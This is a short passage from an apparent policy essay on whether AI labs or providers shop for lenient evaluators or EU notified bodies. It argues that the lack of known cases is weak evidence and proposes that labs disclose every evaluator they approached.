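The opportunities for shopping in the first two rows are documented, but no provider is known to have used a slightly changed application to get a refused AI system past a second notified body. Nor is any frontier lab known to have dropped an evaluator because it expected a bad review. Anthropic instead gave METR much closer access after a critical review.

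But the lack of known cases is weak evidence, because the European procedure is new, its refusals are confidential, and labs rarely publish their contracts with evaluators. An evaluator that a lab considered and rejected might have nothing to publish. Each lab could make shopping visible by listing every outside evaluator it approached about a model, saying which ones completed a review, and explaining why any others did not.
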